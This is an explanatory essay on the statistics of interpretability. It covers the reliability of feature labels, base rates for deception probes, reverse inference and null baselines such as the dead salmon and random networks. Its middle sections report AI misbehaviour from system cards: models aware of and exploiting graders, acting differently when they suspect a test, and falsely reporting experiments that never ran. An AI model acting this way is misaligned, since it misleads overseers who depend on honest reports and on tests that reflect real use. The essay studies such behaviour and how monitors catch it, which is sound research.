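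A brain region's label similarly depends on a database, as with pain and the dACC. A narrow text collection can mislead more than an uneven mix of studies, because it can omit a neuron's other triggers entirely. But researchers can add another collection with a few hours of computing, while they would need years to add a thousand brain scans of fear.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its labels may avoid the illusion because it studied neurons that each promote one particular next word and used the Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text. Both should help, although the paper concedes that a neuron could still activate most strongly in only one kind of text. The 2021 result concerns single neurons and one summary vector per sentence, so it doesn't show how often the labels of sparse autoencoder features change between text collections.

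### False alarms and misses

A good score for a label has to count both false alarms, where the label predicts activity but the feature is silent, and misses, where the feature is active but the label doesn't predict it. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) warns against plain accuracy, because features are silent almost all the time. In the baseball example, predicting activity in exactly the passages about baseball would be right for 97% of the 100,000 passages, while always predicting silence would be right for 99%.

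The recommended alternative is the F₁ score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision, the share of predicted activations that occur, and R is recall, the share of actual activations that the label predicts. The baseball label has a precision of 0.10, a recall of 0.24 and an F₁ of 0.14.

Others test labels on equal numbers of passages where the feature is active and passages where it is silent. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses up to 64 of each and draws the active ones from the stronger half of activations. With equal numbers, always predicting silence can't earn a high score, but the test doesn't show how many false alarms the label would cause in ordinary text.

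Small tests can't rule out a troublesome rate of false alarms either. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for features of a medical search model and predicted whether each feature would be active in a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, with three misses and no false alarms. That is encouraging, although the features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. The feature was inactive in only 15 of the passages, so an actual false-alarm rate as high as 18% could still have produced no false alarms.

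Even if a label perfectly describes the passages that activate a feature, the feature may not activate on many similar ones. Tian and colleagues measured this without using labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured the share that activated the feature, which they call the feature's sensitivity.

The researchers sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, and could test 2,061 of them. Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active for half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (2%) for a fifth or fewer. Human judges who didn't know each passage's source rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so poor imitations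 can't explain the failures.

Most well-labelled features therefore passed this test, but the test was lenient. It excluded rare features and those that often stopped firing when the passage was shortened, which together made up about four fifths of the sample. The new passages also closely imitated the known examples. A feature labelled "harmful requests" could pass by responding to every request like its 15 examples and still miss other kinds of harmful request. Feature absorption is one known cause of such misses. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries.

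Scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the label. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model sees passages with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the label. Chen (2026) examined stored results of this test on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. The software had marked more words in passages where the feature was silent (3.6 on average) than in passages where it was active (1.9). On 500 features set aside for a final check, a rule that only counted the marks had an average accuracy of 90% across the two kinds of passage, compared with 84% for the language models that read the labels.

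The language models don't seem to have used this clue, because when Chen retested one of them without it, the results didn't change. In a test without such clues, another model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.33 when it saw the right labels and at 0.01 when the labels were shuffled, so the labels do contain information about their features. Chen doesn't find that published rankings of features are wrong. But a score of 84% means little until readers know what someone could score without the label, and Chen recommends reporting both figures.

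### A good probe for a rare state

A probe avoids some of these problems because researchers choose the concept first and train the classifier on labelled examples of it. They can then measure the classifier's errors directly, but how much to trust a positive result still depends on the concept's base rate.

Suppose a probe flags 95% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. Its Bayes factor is 95, compared with 2.3 for language in Broca's area. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, then in a million answers the probe flags 950 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones. Only about 9% of the flagged answers (950 of 10,940) are deceptive.

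| Share of answers that are deceptive | Share of flagged answers that are deceptive |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

The first row applies to a test with equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, while one of the last two may apply to ordinary use of a mostly honest model. In that case, 99% of the probe's alarms could be correct in the test, even though more than 90% of the same probe's alarms would be false in ordinary use.

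If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be right, and to about 0.01% for nine in ten to be right. Demonstrating a rate of 0.01% takes around 30,000 honest answers with no false alarms, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N after N trials without an error.

An alarm that is right 9% of the time can still be useful. The flagged answers make up about 1% of all answers and include 95% of the deceptive ones, so a reviewer who reads only those will find deception 87 times as often as in a random sample. But a single alarm doesn't justify saying that the model was being deceptive.

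A second monitor can help if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, 90% of the answers that both flag will be deceptive. If it instead flags half of the honest answers that the first wrongly flagged, only 15% will be. Two monitors that read the same activations may well share mistakes.

### Signs that a model expects a grader

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a detailed attempt to read a model's state from its activations. The card covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one language model, released in June 2026. During training, the model sometimes seemed to take account of how its work would be graded, even when its written reasoning didn't mention a grader. Anthropic called this unverbalized "grader awareness" and studied it in coding exercises, using another version of the model.

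The main tool was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which produces a description of each activation vector rather than one label per feature. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that one copy of the model turns the vector into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate, but this doesn't guarantee that the description is true. For example, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in what the model had read.

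Anthropic had already compared NLA descriptions of earlier models across settings. The descriptions showed signs of awareness of being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, and in under 1% of real conversations. They therefore distinguish the benchmark from ordinary use with a Bayes factor of at least 26, but this shows only that they can indicate when a model is being tested, not that the model is aware of it. The copy that writes the descriptions is itself a language model, and it might infer from a vector that the text looks like a benchmark whether or not the original model did. In the system card, Anthropic gives a similar warning about other NLA descriptions.

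To study grader awareness, the team took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each coding episode and had the NLA describe their activations. A language model then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader, and whether this was passive or part of an attempt to exploit the grader. Awareness was more common in exercises that Anthropic had classified as at high risk of such exploitation, and descriptions of attempts to exploit the grader occurred almost only in those exercises.

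NLAs can generate false details, so the team checked the result with probes. They subtracted the model's activations for "The Assistant is writing code:" from its activations for longer versions that mentioned training and grading. They then measured how closely activations from the coding episodes aligned with each resulting direction. The alignment was stronger in the high-risk exercises. Within those exercises, it was also stronger in episodes that the NLA method had classified as grader-aware, so differences between the two groups of exercises can't explain all of the agreement. However, both methods used the same 50 tokens per episode, so they might share some mistakes.

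The team also looked for grader awareness with sparse autoencoders and could not find it. They suggest that the dictionaries may lack the relevant features, or that they may have missed them when interpreting features. Someone searching through labelled features could therefore have wrongly concluded that grader awareness was absent.

The team then tested whether these representations affect behaviour by suppressing the grader directions while the model worked, gently enough that the quality of its output hardly suffered. As a control, they also steered with a direction derived from the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. When they suppressed the grader directions, the model less often presented minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its good conduct, or declared that it had followed the instructions. Its reward for behaviour in these exercises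 also fell, most of all when they suppressed the direction most specific to exploiting a grader.

This is better evidence than the NLA descriptions alone, because it shows that the directions influence the model's behavior. It does not prove that they represent a belief about a grader, since they could represent a style of writing that suits graded work, and suppressing that style would reduce the same habits. A single control direction also gives little evidence of how much the habits would vary under other unrelated directions.

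Grader awareness was low in transcripts from real use inside Anthropic. When the team rewrote training exercises to look more like real use, the three habits and the reward declined, but NLA-measured awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the exercises must also have encouraged the habits.

Anthropic concluded that grader awareness has some causal effect on the model's behaviour, mainly on superficial presentation, and that other factors matter too. It found no cause for concern about the model's alignment but recommended monitoring grader awareness, because habits learned for a grader may not carry over to real use. This is a reasonable reading of the steering results. Anthropic did not directly test whether grader awareness makes a model more willing to cheat. It describes how this could be tested, by strengthening the representations and looking for more exploitative behaviour.

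### What more data and steering can settle

Researchers who study language models can resolve much of the doubt about labels with tests that brain imagers can't run. They can measure selectivity on millions of inputs, whereas Poldrack's estimate for Broca's area came from 3,222 comparisons. If a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a million honest answers will produce about 1,000 false alarms, and chance would typically shift that count by only 3%. Researchers can also suppress or strengthen a feature and see what changes, as in the steering experiment.

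This reply is strong when people can check the concept independently. They can tell whether a text is in Korean or about baseball, so enough data will show how good the label is. For a state such as deception or awareness of a test, someone must first know which of the million answers are honest, or what the model represented at the time, and more data can't supply that knowledge.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a case in which the transcript alone proves that a model's report was false. An early version of the model, which had no tool for running code, rewrote a computer opponent for a game and reported that one strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. No runs had taken place. According to the NLA descriptions at those words, the model was inventing the experiment, which would mean that its activations represented the report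 as false. One check would be to count how often such descriptions appear when a model has run the code, but the analysis couldn't provide that rate because it looked mostly at transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in these cases. It reports no steering in this part of the assessment.

Another way to obtain a known answer is to train it into the model. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An auditor had to find the motive without access to the training data behind it. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. NLA descriptions can therefore reveal something true about a model that other methods miss, although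 the auditor still failed most of the time.

Steering can show that a representation affects behavior without showing what it represents. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an earlier Anthropic assessment in which suppressing representations of being tested made the model modestly more cooperative with misuse. Anthropic mentions two possible explanations. The model might behave worse whenever it doesn't suspect a test, in which case safety tests would overstate how well it behaves in real use. Or suspecting a test might be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case the same suspicion would also guard against misuse in real use.

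The effect of test awareness on behaviour has become more important as signs of that awareness have become more common. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, a judge model found that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large that influence was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. The objection is fair, because the judge inferred the influence from internal readings. To find out what the model would have done without that awareness, researchers need to change the representation,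 or the evidence that the model is in a test, and run the same scenario again.

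## Systems whose answer is known: a dead salmon, a microprocessor and random networks

Researchers don't know for certain what a language model represents or what the anterior cingulate does, so a method can give wrong results about them for years without anyone noticing. Researchers can catch such errors by testing the method on a system they already understand, and they have done this with a dead salmon, a microprocessor running video games and untrained neural networks.

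### The salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They reported the results in a conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, and later in a journal article with the same title. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of the 8,064 voxels tested were more active during the photographs than during rest. Several formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

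When there is nothing to find, about one test in a thousand still passes a threshold of p < 0.001, so 8,064 tests should produce about 8 false positives. The salmon had twice as many, which is not very surprising, because blurring the image makes neighbouring voxels share their noise, so false positives come in clumps and their number varies a lot from scan to scan. The analysis also ignored the fact that each measurement tends to resemble the one before it, which can make noise look more significant than it is. There are two common ways to correct for the number of tests. One limits the chance of even a single false positive anywhere in the scan. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.000006 for the salmon. Bennett and colleagues used a less strict version that takes account of the blurring. The other method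 limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass, usually to 5%. At p < 0.001, chance would account for about 8 of the salmon's 16 voxels, or half. With either method, no active voxels remained, even after the team relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

Many researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Bennett and colleagues found that 74% of the relevant 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage* had done so, but only 9 of 42 researchers at a conference poster session had. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a count in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction. Some researchers instead ignored small clusters, but this doesn't reliably prevent false positives. In one simulation of pure noise, a threshold of p < 0.005 with a minimum of ten voxels per cluster almost always left at least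 one "active" cluster.

One objection, made in a seminar abstract in Vanderbilt University's *Department of Biostatistics Seminar/Workshop Series* (2013), is that an equally strong finding in a dead minnow would have survived the correction. This is possible because a smaller fish has fewer voxels, so the threshold is less strict. Suppose the strongest voxel has p = 0.0001. It fails the Bonferroni threshold for the salmon but passes the threshold of 0.000125 for a fish with 400 voxels. But if the voxels were independent, noise would produce a voxel that strong in about 4% of scans of the small fish and 55% of scans of the salmon. The correction limits how often a scan produces any false positives, but it can't show whether a particular voxel is one.

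People often cite the salmon as proof that fMRI is unreliable. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, blame this partly on the original article's only figure, which shows the active voxels before correction. The text reports that none remained after correction, but many readers seem to have missed this. The original data are lost, so Taylor and colleagues scanned another dead salmon, this time showing it a flashing checkerboard. They again found clusters before correction and none after.

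Taylor and colleagues also think that strict thresholds have made fMRI look less reproducible than it is, because most published maps leave out everything below the threshold. When about 70 teams analysed the same scans, their thresholded maps overlapped little, but the full maps from a large group of teams were strongly correlated. Taylor and colleagues recommend fading the weaker results instead of hiding them. In the new salmon, this reveals a noisy pattern that doesn't follow the fish's anatomy, which would be a useful warning if a false cluster survived correction.

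The salmon's false activations are a different error from reverse inference, which is a mistake about what a real activation means. Even if Lindstrom had corrected his iPhone scans perfectly, he would have had no grounds for inferring love from activity in the insula. False positives can still weaken reverse inferences based on meta-analytic databases, because false positives scattered through published tables raise P(activity | process) and P(activity | no process) by similar amounts, which pushes the Bayes factor towards 1.

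### Donkey Kong transistors

The salmon data contained only noise. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a system that does a great deal and that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This simple processor ran early computers such as the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors connect, which made it possible to simulate every one of them. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as an animal and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours, then applied standard methods from neuroscience.

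In one experiment, researchers forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the total.) No transistor is specialized for *Donkey Kong*, though a neuroscientist with these results might report finding *Donkey Kong* transistors. The transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as the circuits that add two numbers, and a game fails if it uses the damaged part while starting up.

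Testing only three games makes this mistake easy. Suppose a transistor matters to a random 30% of all games. The chance that it matters to exactly one of any three, and so looks specific to that game, is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 44%. The lesions correctly show that the transistor is needed for that game, but testing more games would soon show that it is needed for others too.

The other methods also produced results that looked like findings about real brains:

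- Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike and compared the spikes with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors had strong "tuning" to brightness, but none of the five they present is directly related to it. They suspect that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game.
- They averaged the switching within patches of the chip, roughly as a voxel averages its neurons. The averages had region-specific rhythms like those of real brains, but the rhythms are a by-product of the computation.
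- They tested whether activity in one patch helps predict later activity in another, a common way to infer that one brain region influences another. This correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results. In *Pitfall*, it missed the influence in the other direction.
- They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them says little about how the chip processes information.

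The last result is also less impressive than it sounds. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable result. They compared these patterns with 25 known signals and show particularly clear matches, but a few good matches among 150 pairs are not surprising.

Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from microprocessors. Brains are noisy, they do many things in parallel, and other parts can sometimes take over from a damaged one. Jonas and Kording also grant that a mammal's brain is far more specialized than the chip. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study, since it has few modules, one type of transistor and no randomness. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

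That last step goes too far. A general-purpose processor is close to a worst case for localization, because its designers meant every program to share the same parts. Lesions may well be more informative in a more specialized system. Whole games are also poor tasks. Jonas and Kording say the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. An experimenter could then compare two programs that differ in one step, much as Han and colleagues did with pairs of prompts. The study is still a good warning against drawing conclusions from a few broad tasks, which researchers often do with both brains and language models.

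### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Before training, a language model's weights are random numbers, so it can't predict text. If an interpretability method's output indicates as much structure in an untrained model as in a trained one, that output is not evidence of anything the trained model has learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this with sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks that split activations into features. They compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to several random versions of each. One version had the model's original weights from before training. In the others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, though one of these versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors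 that represent each token as it enters the network. They had a language model label 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, then scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether marked words fit a label.

In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the labels did little better than chance. The test can therefore detect when there is nothing to label, so the random networks evidently contained something to label.

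In one of the paper's examples, a feature from the untrained version of the largest model responded to the word "papers". Its strongest activations came from passages about abrasive papers, proofreading services and a vehicle's documents. Its label was references to written documents, such as academic papers and court documents. An untrained network gives each token its own vector, so it can distinguish "papers" from other words without representing what papers are.

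Random layers don't necessarily destroy this structure. If an activation vector is the sum of two word vectors, a + b, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wa + Wb, which is still a sum of two vectors that an autoencoder can learn to separate. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks seemed to preserve such structure and perhaps add some of their own. They leave open whether preserving or adding structure matters more in language models.

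Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some widely spread features still had accurate labels, as expected of features that represent concepts. In random models, the spread was usually lower, and features that responded to many different tokens tended to have poor labels. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders find anything real in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real. They also cite a study of chess games in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

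### Sentiment in a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that has since been revised, collects results like these and discusses how to prevent them. In the paper, "dead salmon" means any case where a full analysis produces an explanation for a system that lacks the relevant mechanism.

Its own example is BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of each sentence. They then tested whether the main patterns of variation in each layer correlated with sentiment, meaning whether the review was positive or negative. Some did, at p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

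Like the salmon result, the correlations were not corrected for multiple comparisons. At p < 0.05, one test in twenty passes by chance, and the researchers don't expect these results to survive a correction. But the probe's success is probably real. A random BERT still gives "awful" and "superb" different vectors, so the average for a sentence depends on which of them it contains. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network works out the sentiment of a review.

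*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail:

- The estimate is unreliable, because it changes with the sample or the random seed, or because nobody corrected for the number of tests.
- Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly, as when a researcher insists on a handful of components and the behaviour depends on thousands.
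- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability.
- The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, for example by measuring what a probe can decode and claiming that the network computes it.

The random BERT combines the unreliable estimate with the mismatched claim. To guard against such results, the paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomized copies of the network. If n of B random copies score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

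p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

With 100 random copies, p is about 0.01 if none matches the real network and about 0.06 if five do. The test doesn't require retraining the network, and 20 copies are enough to reach p < 0.05.

The researchers applied it to three probing tasks with 100 random copies each. The first two used BERT and the third used a small Pythia model.

| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
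|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review | Better in every layer | No significant difference in any layer |
| Part of speech of a word | Better in every layer | Better only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Better, even from the embeddings alone | Better in the final layers |

The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and 1,000 sentences may have been too few to establish that advantage. Averaging over tokens also favours the random copies, because it keeps information about which words occur but loses much of what a trained network might add by combining them.

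For the places, the random copies kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The comparison therefore measures what the trained layers add to the information already in the word vectors. Randomizing everything, randomizing a single layer or using a half-trained model would each measure something different. A random network can contain the identity of each word and any pattern that follows from it. If a probe does equally well on a random network, the information may be present in both networks, but training did not make it available.

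A trained network that beats its random copies has passed a fairly easy test. The result suggests that training made the information easier to read, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information.

### Two circuits for one behaviour

Comparing a network with random ones doesn't help when several explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network, which we can imagine as a detector of French text. Units A and B are both 1 if the text is French and 0 if it isn't. The output is 1 if either unit is 1.

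A researcher looks for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour when everything else is silenced. Either A or B gives the right output for every text when the other is silenced. One researcher could therefore report that A detects French and another that B does, and both would have perfect scores. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help them choose between A and B, because the two are the same size.

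In the table, each circuit predicts the output from its own units alone. The researchers could tell the explanations apart by forcing a unit to 1 during a text that isn't French.

| Situation | Real network | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other text, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other text, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

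Only the circuit with both units is right every time. The first two rows can't reveal this, however many texts the researchers try.

Comparison with random networks can't show which mechanism is right either, though it can rule out the hypothesis that there is none. Suppose that no circuit in 100 random copies detects French reliably. Both "A alone" and "B alone" would then beat all 100 and receive the same p-value of about 0.01.

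Ablation has trouble with this network too. Silencing either A or B alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one unit at a time might decide that neither matters. Large networks also have backup pathways, which can let stored facts survive the removal of a component. The paper makes a similar point about causal tracing, which restores one internal state and measures how much of the answer returns. A measurable effect doesn't establish that the component is *the* place where the mechanism lies.

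In the example, we knew which units to force. In a large network, a backup may work only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would expose it. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, for example by saying "either pathway is sufficient", instead of picking one. This is sensible when the set is small enough to describe.

### How much statistics interpretability needs

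One of the five other views the paper answers is that better methods will remove these failures one at a time. It replies that many of the fixes so far, including random baselines, are statistical remedies called something else. Realists think that a network runs one true algorithm and that researchers should look for it, but they too need evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. Others would choose the simplest explanation, but A and B are equally simple. A fourth view treats explanations as descriptive statistics that make no causal claims. The paper accepts this for questions about what occurs together, but not for the claim that a component carries out a particular step.

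Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it is useful. The paper largely agrees but warns that a benchmark without a null model can still reward a spurious result, like the apparent brain activity in the dead salmon. The warning is fair, but a random network may not be the best comparison for a practical tool. Someone testing a deception monitor would learn more by comparing it with a classifier that reads only the model's written output. The monitor could also be useful without identifying a unique mechanism. The paper exempts exploratory research from its framework because that research is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them.

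The paper's broadest claim, that the failures it documents share a root cause in non-identifiability, is less convincing. The random BERT is not an example of non-identifiability by the paper's own account, and the features that Heap and colleagues found need not be either. "The word 'papers'" may correctly explain what activates the feature, and the error would be to attribute the feature to training. Corrections for multiple tests and comparisons with random networks can prevent many such errors with little extra work. For non-identifiability in large networks, the paper proposes a research programme but no general remedy.
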